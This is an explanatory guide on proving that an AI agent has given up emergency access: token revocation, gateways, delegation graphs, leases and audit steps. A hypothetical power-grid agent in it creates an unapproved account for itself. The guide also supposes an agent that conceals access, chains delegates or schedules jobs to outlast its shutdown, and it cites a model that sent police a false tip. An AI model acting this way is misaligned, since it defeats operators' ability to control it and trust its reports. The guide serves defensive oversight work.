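# Verifying That an AI System Has Given Up the Access It Gained in an Emergency

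## What access an AI system can hold after an emergency

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying databases, changing settings, running commands or sending messages, and carries them out through other programs. The agent needs permission to use each program, and organizations usually try to keep its permissions narrow. They may widen them temporarily during a crisis. This is emergency access, which security staff also call break-glass access. An agent may also gain access during the crisis that nobody meant to give it. Afterwards the organization has to withdraw all of this access, and may have to convince a regulator, an insurer or its own board that the withdrawal worked.

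At a hypothetical power company, an AI system normally reads measurements from the grid and drafts work orders for people to approve, but cannot change anything itself. Then a storm blacks out half the region, and the night shift gives the system an administrator account on the outage-management software, a remote connection to the control computers at two substations, and a password for a repair contractor's dispatch system. Over the next 36 hours, the system sets up jobs that re-test damaged lines every few hours and hands the scheduling of repair crews to a second AI agent, which the contractor runs. When its login to one server keeps timing out, it creates a new account there. A week after the power comes back, the head of security has to sign a statement that the system no longer has any of this access.

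### Accounts, tokens, keys and unfinished work

An account is a name that a computer recognizes, together with the permissions attached to it. A service account is for software rather than a person. Agents do not always get their own accounts. In a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organizations ran agents under a shared or generic service account and 31% under a human user's identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). If the night shift lent the AI system an engineer's login, the system's actions during those 36 hours appear in the logs under the engineer's name. The security company Nudge Security describes this confusion in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Closing that account would also lock the engineer out.

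Passwords, keys, certificates and tokens are credentials, which a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Once an account has logged in, software usually sends a token instead of sending the password again. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used standard by which one application lets another act on a user's behalf, defines two kinds of token. A program presents an access token with each request. When that token expires, the program gets a new one by presenting a refresh token, which it sends only to the server that issues tokens.

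An access token may be a reference that the receiving server looks up, or it may contain the permission itself along with a signature. A server that looks up the token can find that it has been revoked, but a server that checks only the signature and the date will accept a revoked token until it expires. Anyone who holds the signing key, the secret used to make these signatures, can create new valid tokens.

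Other keys are simpler and tend to last longer. An API key is a string that a program sends to a service to show that it may use it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that anything with a copy of the key can use it, because the service cannot tell that holder from the intended agent. A service account key similarly lets a program use a service account, and Google Cloud warns customers that anyone who finds the key can reach everything the account can reach.

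A session is a connection that a server has already accepted. Many applications check identity at the start, issue their own session token, and then apply only their own rules. Microsoft notes in its guide to revoking a user's access in an emergency that such an application might never send the user back to the central login service while that token is valid. If the connection to the substations works this way, changing the password would not close it.

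Some of what the AI system leaves behind runs without the system logging in again. A scheduled task is a job that a computer runs at a set time or on a set trigger; the line tests are scheduled tasks. A webhook is an instruction to one service to send a message to a given address whenever some event occurs, and that message can start a program at the other end. Requests can also sit in a queue until a machine processes them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call all such things carriers, including credentials and sessions, and define a carrier as "any durable or live object that can preserve, transmit, or exercise authority".

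Work that the system has handed to other agents is harder to trace. The contractor's agent may hold a token that the power company's system passed on, or a narrower token derived from it. Some token formats let the holder make the narrower token without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may have no record of how many exist. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, lead ed., 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, treats revocation along a chain of agents like this as a largely unsolved problem.

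The system can also hold an account that it created for itself. This account has its own password and can have its own keys and tasks. Closing the administrator account used to create it may not affect it.

### Granted access and taken access

Operators granted the administrator account, the substation connection and the contractor's password. Somebody approved each one, and a ticket, a message or an entry in the login system should show it, but records made in a crisis may be incomplete. NIST, the US standards agency, observes that organizations set up emergency accounts quickly and may bypass their normal authorization process (reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*). If a supervisor read out a password over the phone, the only trace may be the login that followed. The company can still rebuild most of this list by asking its staff.

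No such list exists for access the system took. This access includes the new account, and would include any password the system found in a configuration file and used, or any session it opened from one machine to another. Investigators have to reconstruct it from the logs of every machine the system could reach.

The problem exists even when an agent is retired outside an emergency. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (Help Net Security, 2026) points out that IT departments have a checklist for departing engineers but seldom have one for agents. An agent may share a token with two older automations, and then nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent and which to the programs still running. Surapani and colleagues describe a worse case, the "shadow agent", which nobody registered, so it is missing from the inventory, and the services it uses may receive only a generic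 key.

Some access is hard to classify as granted or taken. An administrator account normally includes the right to create other accounts, so the power company's system arguably broke no rule when it made one. But nobody approved the new account and no list names it, so the person who has to certify its removal should count it as taken.

### Stopping, revoking, expiry, rotation and deletion

Stopping the AI system's process ends its planning but little else. The tokens stay valid, the line tests run at the next hour, and the contractor's agent keeps scheduling crews. In a table of what different observations establish, Zhu and Wang note that process exit shows that one process ended, but leaves open whether authority had already passed into remote tasks, credentials, triggers or queues. Requesting cancellation may not stop a task either. In the Model Context Protocol, which connects models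 to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another, cancellation depends on the cooperation of the service at the other end, which can acknowledge the request while the underlying work continues.

Revocation withdraws a permission before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way for a program to tell the issuing server that it no longer needs a token. The server should then void the token at once, but according to the paper's final draft, the change may reach some servers before others. Aikido, a security firm, found that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, while deleted service account keys stopped after about five seconds.

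Some tokens cannot be revoked, so the operator has to wait for them to expire. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can revoke refresh tokens but not access tokens, which last an hour by default. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) lists this as a limitation of revoking refresh tokens. Microsoft's guide describes a workaround called continuous access evaluation, which cuts off access tokens in near real time, but only in applications that support it.

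Credentials created with a revoked credential may also keep working. According to Google Cloud's command reference, deleting a service account key does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued from that key. The rules can differ even within a single product. On GitHub, a deploy key gives a script access to a code repository. According to GitHub, revoking an OAuth app token deletes any deploy key created with it, but revoking a GitHub App's user access token leaves the deploy key working. An operator who has seen only one of these behaviours could easily assume it applies to both kinds of token.

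Revoking access also does not stop a request the AI system has already sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a request that times out. Revoking the permission blocks a second attempt, but the operator still does not know whether the service carried out the first. If the AI system sent a switching order to a substation just before the company revoked its token, somebody has to check with the substation whether the order was carried out.

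When access expires automatically, nobody has to remember to revoke it. NIST's control on temporary and emergency accounts, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, calls for removing or disabling them automatically after a set period rather than at the administrator's convenience. But there is a good reason to give an emergency account no end date. According to a US security requirement on STIG Viewer (2021), automatic shutoff may make maintenance during the emergency impossible. The power company therefore cannot assume that its administrator account has lapsed. A one-hour access token also provides little assurance if the system holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens. The system may well hold one, since long tasks can outlast the token they started with.

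Rotation replaces a secret, so every copy of the old one stops working, including copies nobody knew about. It therefore suits the contractor's password, which the AI system may have written into any number of scripts. Rotation does not change the account or its permissions, and it may leave active the sessions and tokens that the system obtained with the old secret. It can also leave other keys in place. On GitHub, for example, regenerating a personal access token does not delete a deploy key made with it, although deleting the token does. For accounts in a company's on-premises directory, Microsoft advises resetting the password twice if an intruder may have had it, especially if changes are slow to spread between servers. Rotation also stops every legitimate program that used the old secret until someone gives it the new one, a problem that revoking a token used by only one agent avoids.

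Deletion removes the identity itself. South's white paper distinguishes it from revocation, which can leave an agent's registration and its trust relationships with other systems in place as a dormant threat. Deletion is supposed to remove these too, provided that every connected system receives the instruction and acts on it. Even then, things the identity created may survive. GitLab, another store for program code, warns in its documentation that deploy keys keep working after an administrator removes their creator from the project.

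Deleting accounts too early can also destroy the records that lead to those things. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended, retired) so that audit records survive and nobody confuses revocation with deletion. That is a reason for the power company to suspend the accounts first, find out what they created, and only then delete them.

### The question the company has to answer

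The head of security may have done all five things and still be unable to sign the statement. It must establish whether a named system, or any work it started, still has any way to act at a named moment.

The moment matters because it separates what can still happen from what has already happened. The system has already opened a breaker on the night of the storm and read some information, and revocation cannot recall information that a service has delivered. The phrase about work it started covers the line tests and the contractor's agent, which run whether or not the AI system does. "Any path" includes unknown credentials, so checking every known credential is not enough.

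Zhu and Wang ask much the same question and use it to define completion formally. In their example, a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. These observations are all accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the work is finished, because a remote queue had already accepted a message that a remote worker can still act on. Shutting down the worker would be the wrong fix, because it may also have valid work from someone else. The contractor's agent could be in the same position, scheduling crews under both an ordinary repair contract and the emergency request. The company can let the agent keep working, provided that the emergency work cannot continue and the permission behind it can no longer be used.

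Asking the AI system what access it still holds may not produce a complete answer, partly because the system may lack the information. It may have kept no record of a job it set up thirty hours earlier. A copy of its token may remain in a log file or a backup, and the contractor's agent may have derived further tokens without reporting them.

Even with better records, the system's statement would not be independent evidence. A system would report that it had given up all its access whether it had done so, had overlooked an account, or was concealing one, so the report cannot help anyone tell these cases apart. This is a problem even without bad intent. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable judges of permission, and would treat a model's output as one input to a decision about access, never as the decision itself. Zhu and Wang are stricter about shutdown. Under their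 rules, when evidence that an agent has stopped is missing, the agent's own assertion can never justify a finding of success.

It is still worth asking the system what access it has, because it may name an account that nobody had found, which the security team can then look for. A report that nothing is left is less useful, because the team still has to check the same machines.

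## What can be proved about withdrawn access

To sign the statement, the head of security has to know that no further request from the AI system, or from work it started, will succeed. The available records mostly show past events, such as the login service recording a revocation, a server acknowledging a message, or a process exiting. Several papers, most from 2026, give proofs of when such records justify the conclusion that the access is gone. The proofs hold only under certain conditions, and a company recovering from a storm may not meet all of them.

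### Notices that never reach the gateway

A gateway is a checkpoint that allows or blocks the AI system's requests to a tool or a machine. Gateways may keep their own copy of each permission, so a gateway at a substation can go on accepting a permission after a central service has revoked it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) splits the route from the central record to the substation into six stages.

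| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer, which granted the permission, has recorded the revocation. |
| C1 | The sender has placed a signed notice in a durable queue. |
| C2 | The receiving server has acknowledged the notice. |
| C3 | The receiving server has verified the notice and stored it durably. |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has installed the refusal and returned a receipt. |
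| C5 | No forbidden effect has passed through any of these gateways during the observation window. |

The observation window is the stated period during which investigators watch for use of the withdrawn access. For a permission e, a window W and the set G(e) of gateways that might accept the permission, the paper defines completion as follows:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

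C1 to C3 do not appear in the formula because they record only how far the notice has travelled.

Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can reliably conclude that access has ended from C3 alone, the point at which the notice is signed, delivered and safely stored. Two outcomes are still possible after that point. In one, both substation gateways install the refusal and turn away every later call. In the other, the link between the receiving server and one gateway fails just after the server has stored the notice, so that gateway keeps its old permission and a switching order goes through.

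The records up to C3 are identical on both mornings, so any rule that uses only those records must give the same answer for both. A rule that answers "complete" is wrong about the morning when the order went through, and a rule that answers "not complete" cannot certify the morning when the revocation worked. More careful records of C0 to C3 would not help, because the two mornings would still match.

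The company can overcome this by collecting evidence from both the gateways and the equipment behind them. Otherwise it has to make a stronger assumption about the network, for example that every message arrives within a known time, or that a gateway refuses all requests once it loses contact with the centre. Automatic refusal would also block legitimate requests whenever a storm cuts a substation's link, and the paper does not recommend it for every case. If message delays have no limit, no protocol can force the change onto a gateway that stays unreachable, so somebody may have to drive there and disconnect it.

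A receipt from the gateway shows that the gateway installed the refusal, but this is not enough either, because an order may already have passed through or the refusal may not work. C5 therefore requires an observation that does not depend on the gateway's response. At a substation, that could mean checking the breaker itself as well as the gateway's log.

The observation also has to include actual attempts to use the old permission. Liu and colleagues built a monitoring program that fixes the gateways, calls and window in advance, and reports completion only when it has a recorded outcome for every call. If nobody tried the old permission all week, the result would be indeterminate. A late receipt cannot erase a violation the program has already recorded. The researchers' test calls had reversible effects, such as creating a file. A test call on a live grid should also do no harm if it succeeds.

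The verdict covers only the registered gateways, calls and window. A seven-day window provides no evidence about a job scheduled for day 30, unless that job must pass through a gateway that already blocks it. The program also accepts the evidence for C0 to C2 without checking it.

### Work that the system has already handed on

Work that the AI system started earlier may continue without another permission check. In Zhu and Wang's example of the queued message, the agent also made a reservation with an outside provider before the shutdown. At the power company, this could be a hold on a repair crew for the next morning. The provider checked the permission when it accepted the hold, but may not check again when a remote worker confirms it. If it doesn't, the worker can read the queued message and turn the hold into a firm booking, even though the token no longer works.

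The paper calls the state the company wants "authorization quiescence." It applies to one root, an original grant from which other permissions derive, such as the night shift's emergency grant. Quiescence requires that no future effect needing permission can rely on that grant. It also requires an account of every relevant effect that providers accepted under the grant before they stopped honoring it.

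The procedure begins when a central ledger retires the grant in one indivisible step. After this cut-off, nobody can issue or widen a permission under the grant. The same step freezes the list of places the company must check and the list of messages sent under the grant before the cut-off. It does not stop anything that already has permission, so the hold on the repair crew remains in place.

Each provider therefore has to install its own barrier. The contractor's dispatch system would first confirm that the cut-off is genuine, then write the barrier into the same log where it records incoming requests. It would refuse any request under the old grant that comes after the barrier. A request accepted before the barrier may stand, but the provider must issue a receipt for it and show that the request cannot lead to anything further. To decide whether the dispatch system's 512th request came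 in time, a checker only needs to see whether it precedes the barrier in that system's log, without comparing its position to that of the cut-off in the ledger.

Even when every provider has a barrier and reports that nothing is pending, a message may be in transit between two of them. Suppose the power company's server reports an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the contractor's server reports an empty inbox just before it accepts that message. Both reports are true, but the work is still pending.

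Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier. The sender records each dispatch, and the receiver must record exactly one outcome: it accepted the message into a named piece of work, refused it at the barrier, or let it expire under an enforced deadline. The identifiers sent, frozen at the cut-off and settled must all match. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

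A verifier then returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and every item has an acceptable outcome. "Not quiescent" means the verifier knows of a live item, such as an open task or an unsettled message, even if some evidence is also missing. "Indeterminate" means the verifier knows of no live item, but some evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer, retrying or taking a majority vote cannot turn either of the last two verdicts into "quiescent".

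The head of security should expect a result of "indeterminate" quite often. If the contractor's system cannot list its pending jobs, install a barrier or confirm final outcomes, evidence from other sources cannot show whether the AI has given up its access. As in the proof about gateways, two histories can produce identical evidence when only one of them contains a job that will still run.

Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate of quiescence is never false if nine assumptions hold. The most demanding are that:

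- every new permission under the grant passes through the central issuer;
- every task and credential carries a record of the authority it relies on;
- every effect passes through a provider that enforces its barrier and can list what it accepted earlier;
- the list of places and message channels is complete.

The remaining assumptions include unforgeable signatures and records that survive a crash. The proof holds even if the AI system does not cooperate and instead creates long chains of delegates, schedules delayed jobs and tries to act before the shutdown finishes, but it does not cover a provider that fabricates its evidence. Two further assumptions, roughly that every provider eventually answers and every message eventually settles, ensure that the company gets a certificate. If a provider never answers, the company gets no certificate rather than a false one.

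### Workers with a second source of authority

The contractor's agent also works under an ordinary repair contract, so the company cannot just follow the chain of grants from the emergency request and delete every permission along it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define what a revocation should remove instead. They treat each grant as an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid arrows reaches it from a root. Removing an arrow e from the graph G should then take authority away from this set of agents:

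T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain reaches, and the backslash means "without". An agent belongs to T exactly when every chain leading to it uses e, because removing e breaks only the chains that use it, and an agent keeps its authority as long as one chain remains.

In the paper's example, A and B each delegate to a worker C, which delegates to D. If A's grant to C is withdrawn, C and D should both keep their access, because they still have authority through B. Deleting everything downstream of A's grant would remove both. Working out who should lose access takes little computation, since a computer only has to trace the graph of grants once with A's grant and once without it.

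A deletion can also stop too early. Suppose D belongs to another company and gets all its authority through C, which gets all of its own through A. Withdrawing A's grant should then remove both C and D, but a deletion confined to the first company's records would miss D. This error can affect the contractor's agent and anything it has delegated to.

Withdrawing several grants at once causes a different problem. If the company withdraws both A's and B's grants to C, C should lose its authority. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will leave C active, because in each check the other grant remains. A company ending emergency access is likely to withdraw many grants together, so it has to calculate their combined effect.

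*VERA* assumes that one valid chain is enough, so a switching order that needs two approvals would require a different rule. The result is exact only for the grants and revocations the verifier has seen, and the paper leaves the delivery of revocation notices to other systems. The calculation applies to one permission at a time, so the ordinary contract protects only the permissions it grants.

Even if the contractor's agent may continue working, Zhu and Wang allow an emergency job in its queue to continue only if a fresh authorization decision moves it to a current grant that does not depend on the retired one. The job must stay the same and gain no wider powers. Somebody therefore has to check that the agent's repair contract covers that particular job, and record the change of grant. If the job needed both grants together, it has to end.

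### Secrets that somebody may have copied

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools. In that analysis, 53% of the servers relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. These can be copied without leaving a mark on the original.

It is practically impossible to prove that the AI system has destroyed every copy of the contractor's password. The system may have deleted its only copy, or it may have saved another elsewhere first. Unless the company recorded everything that left every machine where the password was readable, its evidence could look the same in both cases. A search can turn up a copy, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

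Rotating a secret makes every copy of the old one useless, so the company doesn't have to search for copies. It then has to show that each server rejects the old secret, which is the gateway problem again, but at least it can list and test the servers. Rotating a signing key takes more work because every server that trusted the old key must stop trusting it, and tokens that legitimate programs obtained under that key stop working too.

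A company can also issue a key that nobody can copy. In Ganesan's design, a security chip generates a separate private key for each agent and each service, and the key never leaves the chip. The agent asks a separate program, the authenticator, to have the chip sign a request. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived access token that works only with that key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. Each signature includes a counter that must rise every time. If it has not risen, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes it. The chip's manufacturer provides a way to attest where the key is stored. After a revocation at the central login service, the authenticator destroys the key.

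With such a key, the company has to find out who can still get the chip to sign, rather than where copies might be. The authenticator is supposed to refuse any process that it did not launch, but Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker on systems that cannot reliably trace where a process came from. The design also does not cover attackers with administrator rights on the machine, and an AI system may receive those rights in an emergency. Nobody has yet built the full design, and its security analysis is an informal argument, not a proof.

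A third approach is never to give the agent the secret. A credential broker keeps it and acts on the agent's behalf. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one such system, SUDP, in which a custodian checks that the user approved a specific operation and then carries it out itself. The agent has no secret to return, so the company withdraws access by telling the broker to stop.

The broker may still hold an ordinary password, as Ganesan points out about vaults and proxies, so anyone who copies it from the broker can use it. The broker also protects only access that goes through it. If it fails during the storm and a supervisor reads the password out over the phone, the company again has a password that somebody may have copied.

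### Access that ends without a message

A lease is a permission that ends at a stated time unless the issuer renews it. A substation gateway would therefore stop accepting the AI system when the lease ran out, even if the gateway never received a revocation notice.

The company then depends on the gateway's clock instead of the network. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the time comes from an authenticated source and clock error and delay have stated limits. The expiry must also cover work derived from the lease. If the AI system used a one-hour lease to create an account with no end date, the lease's expiry doesn't show that the account has been closed.

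A fast agent can make many unauthorized requests after its access is revoked but before its lease runs out. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures this exposure as v × TTL, where v is the agent's speed and TTL is the length of the lease. With a 60-second lease, a person making one request per second could make 60 unauthorized requests, an agent making 100 per second could make 6,000, and an agent making 10,000 per second could make 600,000. These are upper limits, which assume that access is revoked right at the start of the lease.

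Sending a revocation to everyone at once limits the operations the agent can still carry out to its speed multiplied by the network delay. But if the issuer waits for every holder to confirm, one offline holder can stall the process or leave the access open. Parakhin prefers a permission that allows n operations, after which the agent must obtain a new one. If the issuer revokes the permission after k operations and refuses to renew it, the agent can carry out at most n − k more, however fast it works.

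The limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten delegates, each holding its own permission, could trigger ten times as many operations. A limit on the number of operations also doesn't expire, so an agent that stops with 20 left could use them months later. A company that wants to declare the emergency access closed would need a time limit as well. The number of operations is also a poor measure of harm, because a switching order that could black out a town counts the same as a meter reading.

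Short leases are riskier for the company while the emergency lasts. Over the 36 hours of the storm response, a one-hour lease needs 35 renewals, and each depends on a connection to the issuer that the storm may have cut. If a renewal fails halfway through a switching sequence, the AI system loses control after moving only some of the breakers. The operators then have to finish the sequence by hand, possibly without knowing how far it got. A six-hour lease needs only five renewals, but even at one request per second it allows up to 21,600 requests after a revocation that never arrives. Staff at the substation could extend a lease themselves, but that would be another emergency grant to record and withdraw.

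### Whether withdrawn access can come back

Even after the company has removed every permission it meant to remove, the AI system, or an agent it worked with, may still hold some harmless-looking right that it can use to regain the others. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether existing rights can be used to obtain a particular further right.

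Their model is a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a program, each column for an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In this model, a starting table is "safe" for a given right if no sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that did not contain it before.

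The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape and owns the next subject, which keeps the squares in order. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents the symbol on its square, and the subject for the square being read holds another that represents the machine's current state. The commands copy the machine's moves, and one of them creates a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right then appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every table. There is even one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting table.

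Some restricted systems escape this result:

- If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide safety. Harrison and colleagues did not consider such systems realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.
- If no command can create subjects or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete. That makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and no method is known that stays fast as such systems grow.
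- Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 in which the time needed to decide security grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in the proof about commands with a single operation, which wrongly treated deletions as irrelevant. They repaired that proof and showed that the main result stands, even for versions of the question that ask about one particular subject and object, which are closer to what the power company wants to know.

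The result rules out a universal method, but Harrison and colleagues stress that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. They also advise leaving trusted people out of the test, because human administrators can always grant access again and a test that includes them will always find a leak. The company should therefore ask what the AI system, the account it created and the contractor's agent could regain between them. If these can no longer create accounts, grant rights or trigger any program that does so for them, they can regain nothing.

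### The list that the proofs depend on

The table in that last test has to include the account that the AI system created for itself, but people may not know that account exists. The other proofs also depend on a complete list. Liu, Yu and Zhang restrict their verdict to registered gateways. *VERA* relies on a signed list of every agent that has authority.

Omitting a system from the list does more damage than listing one that cannot supply evidence. If the contractor's dispatch system is listed but has no evidence to supply, Zhu and Wang's procedure returns "indeterminate", and the head of security knows where to look. If it is missing from the list, the procedure can return "quiescent" while jobs are still running there. The paper's proof does not cover omissions, which the paper leaves to an audit of the list.

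Zhu and Wang require the list to name every place where credentials and jobs can exist and every channel between those places, rather than every credential and job. Each place must then be able to report what it contains. This is more manageable because the company can try to list every server that would accept a password, even though it cannot list every copy of the password. The company also doesn't need to know in advance that the AI system created an account, as long as the list includes the server where the account exists and that server can produce a full list of its accounts.

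## How to audit credentials, remote connections and scheduled tasks

An audit goes through every place where access could exist and collects evidence about each account, connection and job there. The order of the work matters. Deleting an account too early can destroy evidence, and a slow revocation gives the AI system time to create more access. A workable order is:

1. Choose the exact time at which the access should end.
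2. Copy the logs to a place the AI system cannot reach.
3. List the access twice, once from the records of what staff granted and once from the machines themselves.
4. Disable any job that would react to a shutdown, then revoke everything else.
5. Try the old access and record what happens.
6. Watch for attempts to use it.
7. Have somebody who did none of this work check the evidence and sign.

If the AI system is causing harm, the power company cannot wait for a complete list. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) advises stopping unsafe activity immediately and then checking what is still running. But a week after the storm, the company has time to prepare.

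### Preparing the evidence

Suppose the company chooses noon on a Tuesday as the deadline. Its machines' clocks will differ slightly, so the auditors compare each one with a trusted clock and record the difference. If a substation computer's clock is four minutes slow, a command logged at 11:58 arrived at 12:02, after the deadline. Staff also need to know that any access they give the AI system after noon is a new grant and needs its own ticket. Otherwise an engineer might restore a login at 12:30 without a ticket, and the audit would report a failed revocation.

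The auditors save the logs before anyone revokes anything, because even restarting a server clears its list of open connections. NHIMG, a trade site about software identities, gives the same advice. US government recommendations from October 2026 call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs with enough detail to reconstruct what an agent did, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The AI system had administrator rights on the power company's outage-management server and could have edited the logs there, so the auditors should rely on log copies that went to another machine as the events happened, or on records from the machines the server contacted.

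Logs also have to go back far enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A company that kept its logs for only 30 days would no longer have had the records from when the tip was sent.

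Auditors compile the list of granted access from tickets, messages and interviews with the night shift. They compile the other list by checking each machine for its accounts, the keys it accepts, current connections and scheduled tasks. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends cataloguing these identities before any incident. Saul's catalogue includes API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens, execution roles (the permissions a program takes on while it runs) and trust between services.

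Searching the machines for the AI system's name will miss some access. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent choosing an action, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. According to South's white paper, a server that connects a model to outside tools has to log in to those tools itself, often through a custom arrangement. The contractor's dispatch system might therefore list only that server's account, so the auditors have to find out which agents could use it.

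The auditors can compare the current configuration with a backup from the day before the storm and require an explanation for every difference. This would reveal the account that the AI system created and an old maintenance account that gained administrator rights during the storm. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends immediate alerts whenever anyone changes an agent's permissions. With such alerts, the company would already have a dated record of many of these differences.

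Some items will appear on only one list. If an account exists on a machine but not in the grant records, the AI system may have created it or taken it over. An item that appears only in the grant records is also worth investigating, since it may have expired or may be on a machine that nobody searched.

The auditors should compile the machine-side list again after the revocation. The AI system still had its access while they compiled the first one, so it could have added something in the meantime.

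### Tokens and signing keys

When a program asks a login server to revoke a token, a reply of code 200 is weak evidence that the token has stopped working. Under the OAuth revocation standard (Lodderstedt et al.), the server sends 200 if it revoked the token or if the submitted token was invalid. If somebody submits a token with a character missing, the server therefore returns 200 while the real token keeps working.

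According to its documentation, the login product AuthHero also replies 200 but does nothing when the token belongs to a program other than the one making the request. Under the standard, the server should report an error. A security team that submitted the AI system's token through its own tool could see a 200 and wrongly conclude that it had revoked the token.

If the server returns code 503, the team must assume the token still exists and may try again later. An "unsupported token type" error means the server cannot revoke that kind of token. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

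The team should revoke the refresh token first, because revoking an access token may leave the refresh token working. Revoking the refresh token should also end the access tokens from the same grant, if the server can revoke access tokens. The auditors can then try to exchange the old refresh token for a new access token. AuthHero's server should refuse the exchange with an "invalid_grant" error.

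This method requires a copy of the token, which the company may not have. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request for the login server to revoke all of a named user's tokens. The server must also make the user log in again before it issues new ones. If the AI system still has the password, it can log in again too, so the company has to change the password first.

In Parecki's design, the server replies with code 204 when revocation has begun, possibly before it has finished. Once the server has revoked all the tokens and begun requiring a new login, it can confirm this by sending a "session revoked" event through Shared Signals, a framework that services use to notify one another of security events. This confirmation is optional, and the proposal is a draft that expires on August 29, 2026, so the power company cannot assume that its login provider supports it.

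Parecki also lets a server report success without revoking access tokens, because it may be unable to revoke those that other servers check only by signature and expiry date. Federal guidance from September 2026 describes the same limit, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The company can wait for these tokens to expire or publish a list of revoked tokens, but the list works only on servers that check it.

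Replacing the signing key can end the tokens sooner, but an ordinary rotation usually does not. The login service starts signing with a new key, while other servers trust the old one until its last tokens expire. This keeps legitimate programs running, but it also keeps the AI system's token working. To cut that token off immediately, the company has to remove the old key, including any stored copies, from every server that trusts it.

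If the AI system could have copied the signing key, the company can't just wait for existing tokens to expire, because the system could create new ones with any expiry date. The company has to replace the key and check that every server rejects a token signed with the old one. The test should include servers that were never supposed to trust that key. Biometric Update describes an attack in which Microsoft's business services accepted forged tokens signed with a key for consumer accounts, because of a fault in how the services checked tokens.

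If the login service belongs to a cloud provider, the company cannot do all of this alone. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) lists revoking access and responding to compromised signing keys among the tasks that the provider and customer must coordinate.

API keys often have no expiry date, so the auditors should try every old key they have. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, reported that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break*, 2026). The figure covers only secrets that GitGuardian found, so it does not measure how often emergency credentials still work.

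### Remote connections

Disabling an account may not close its open connections. Many virtual private network (VPN) gateways, which give remote computers a protected connection into the company's network, check the account only when the connection opens. If the AI system connected to a substation at 11:30 and the company disabled its account at noon, the connection could still be open that evening. Wes (2026) warns more generally in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* that intruders may keep their access at one service after responders have closed the account, replaced the signing key or withdrawn the token at another.

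Before anyone closes a session, the auditors should ask the control room whether a switching sequence is in progress. The company should block new logins before it closes open sessions, because otherwise the software at the other end may reconnect within seconds. The auditors then check for remaining sessions on the VPN gateway, on any machine that relays connections and on the substation computer, since a session may not have come through the gateway.

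SSH is a common way to run commands on a remote machine. A user can log in with a private key if the machine's list of accepted keys includes the matching public key. On many Linux systems, locking the account's password does not block key logins, so the company must also remove the key from the list. Each account normally has its own list. An AI system with administrator rights could have added its key to the list for an engineer's account, so the auditors should check every account's list and match each key to a person or program that still needs it.

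Some organizations sign SSH certificates instead of listing each key. Auditors then need to find out which certificates the signing service issued during the emergency, when they expire and whether each machine checks a list of revoked ones. They also need to look for connections that are still open, because software can start a new session over an existing SSH connection without presenting the key again. Closing the visible command window may leave the connection open.

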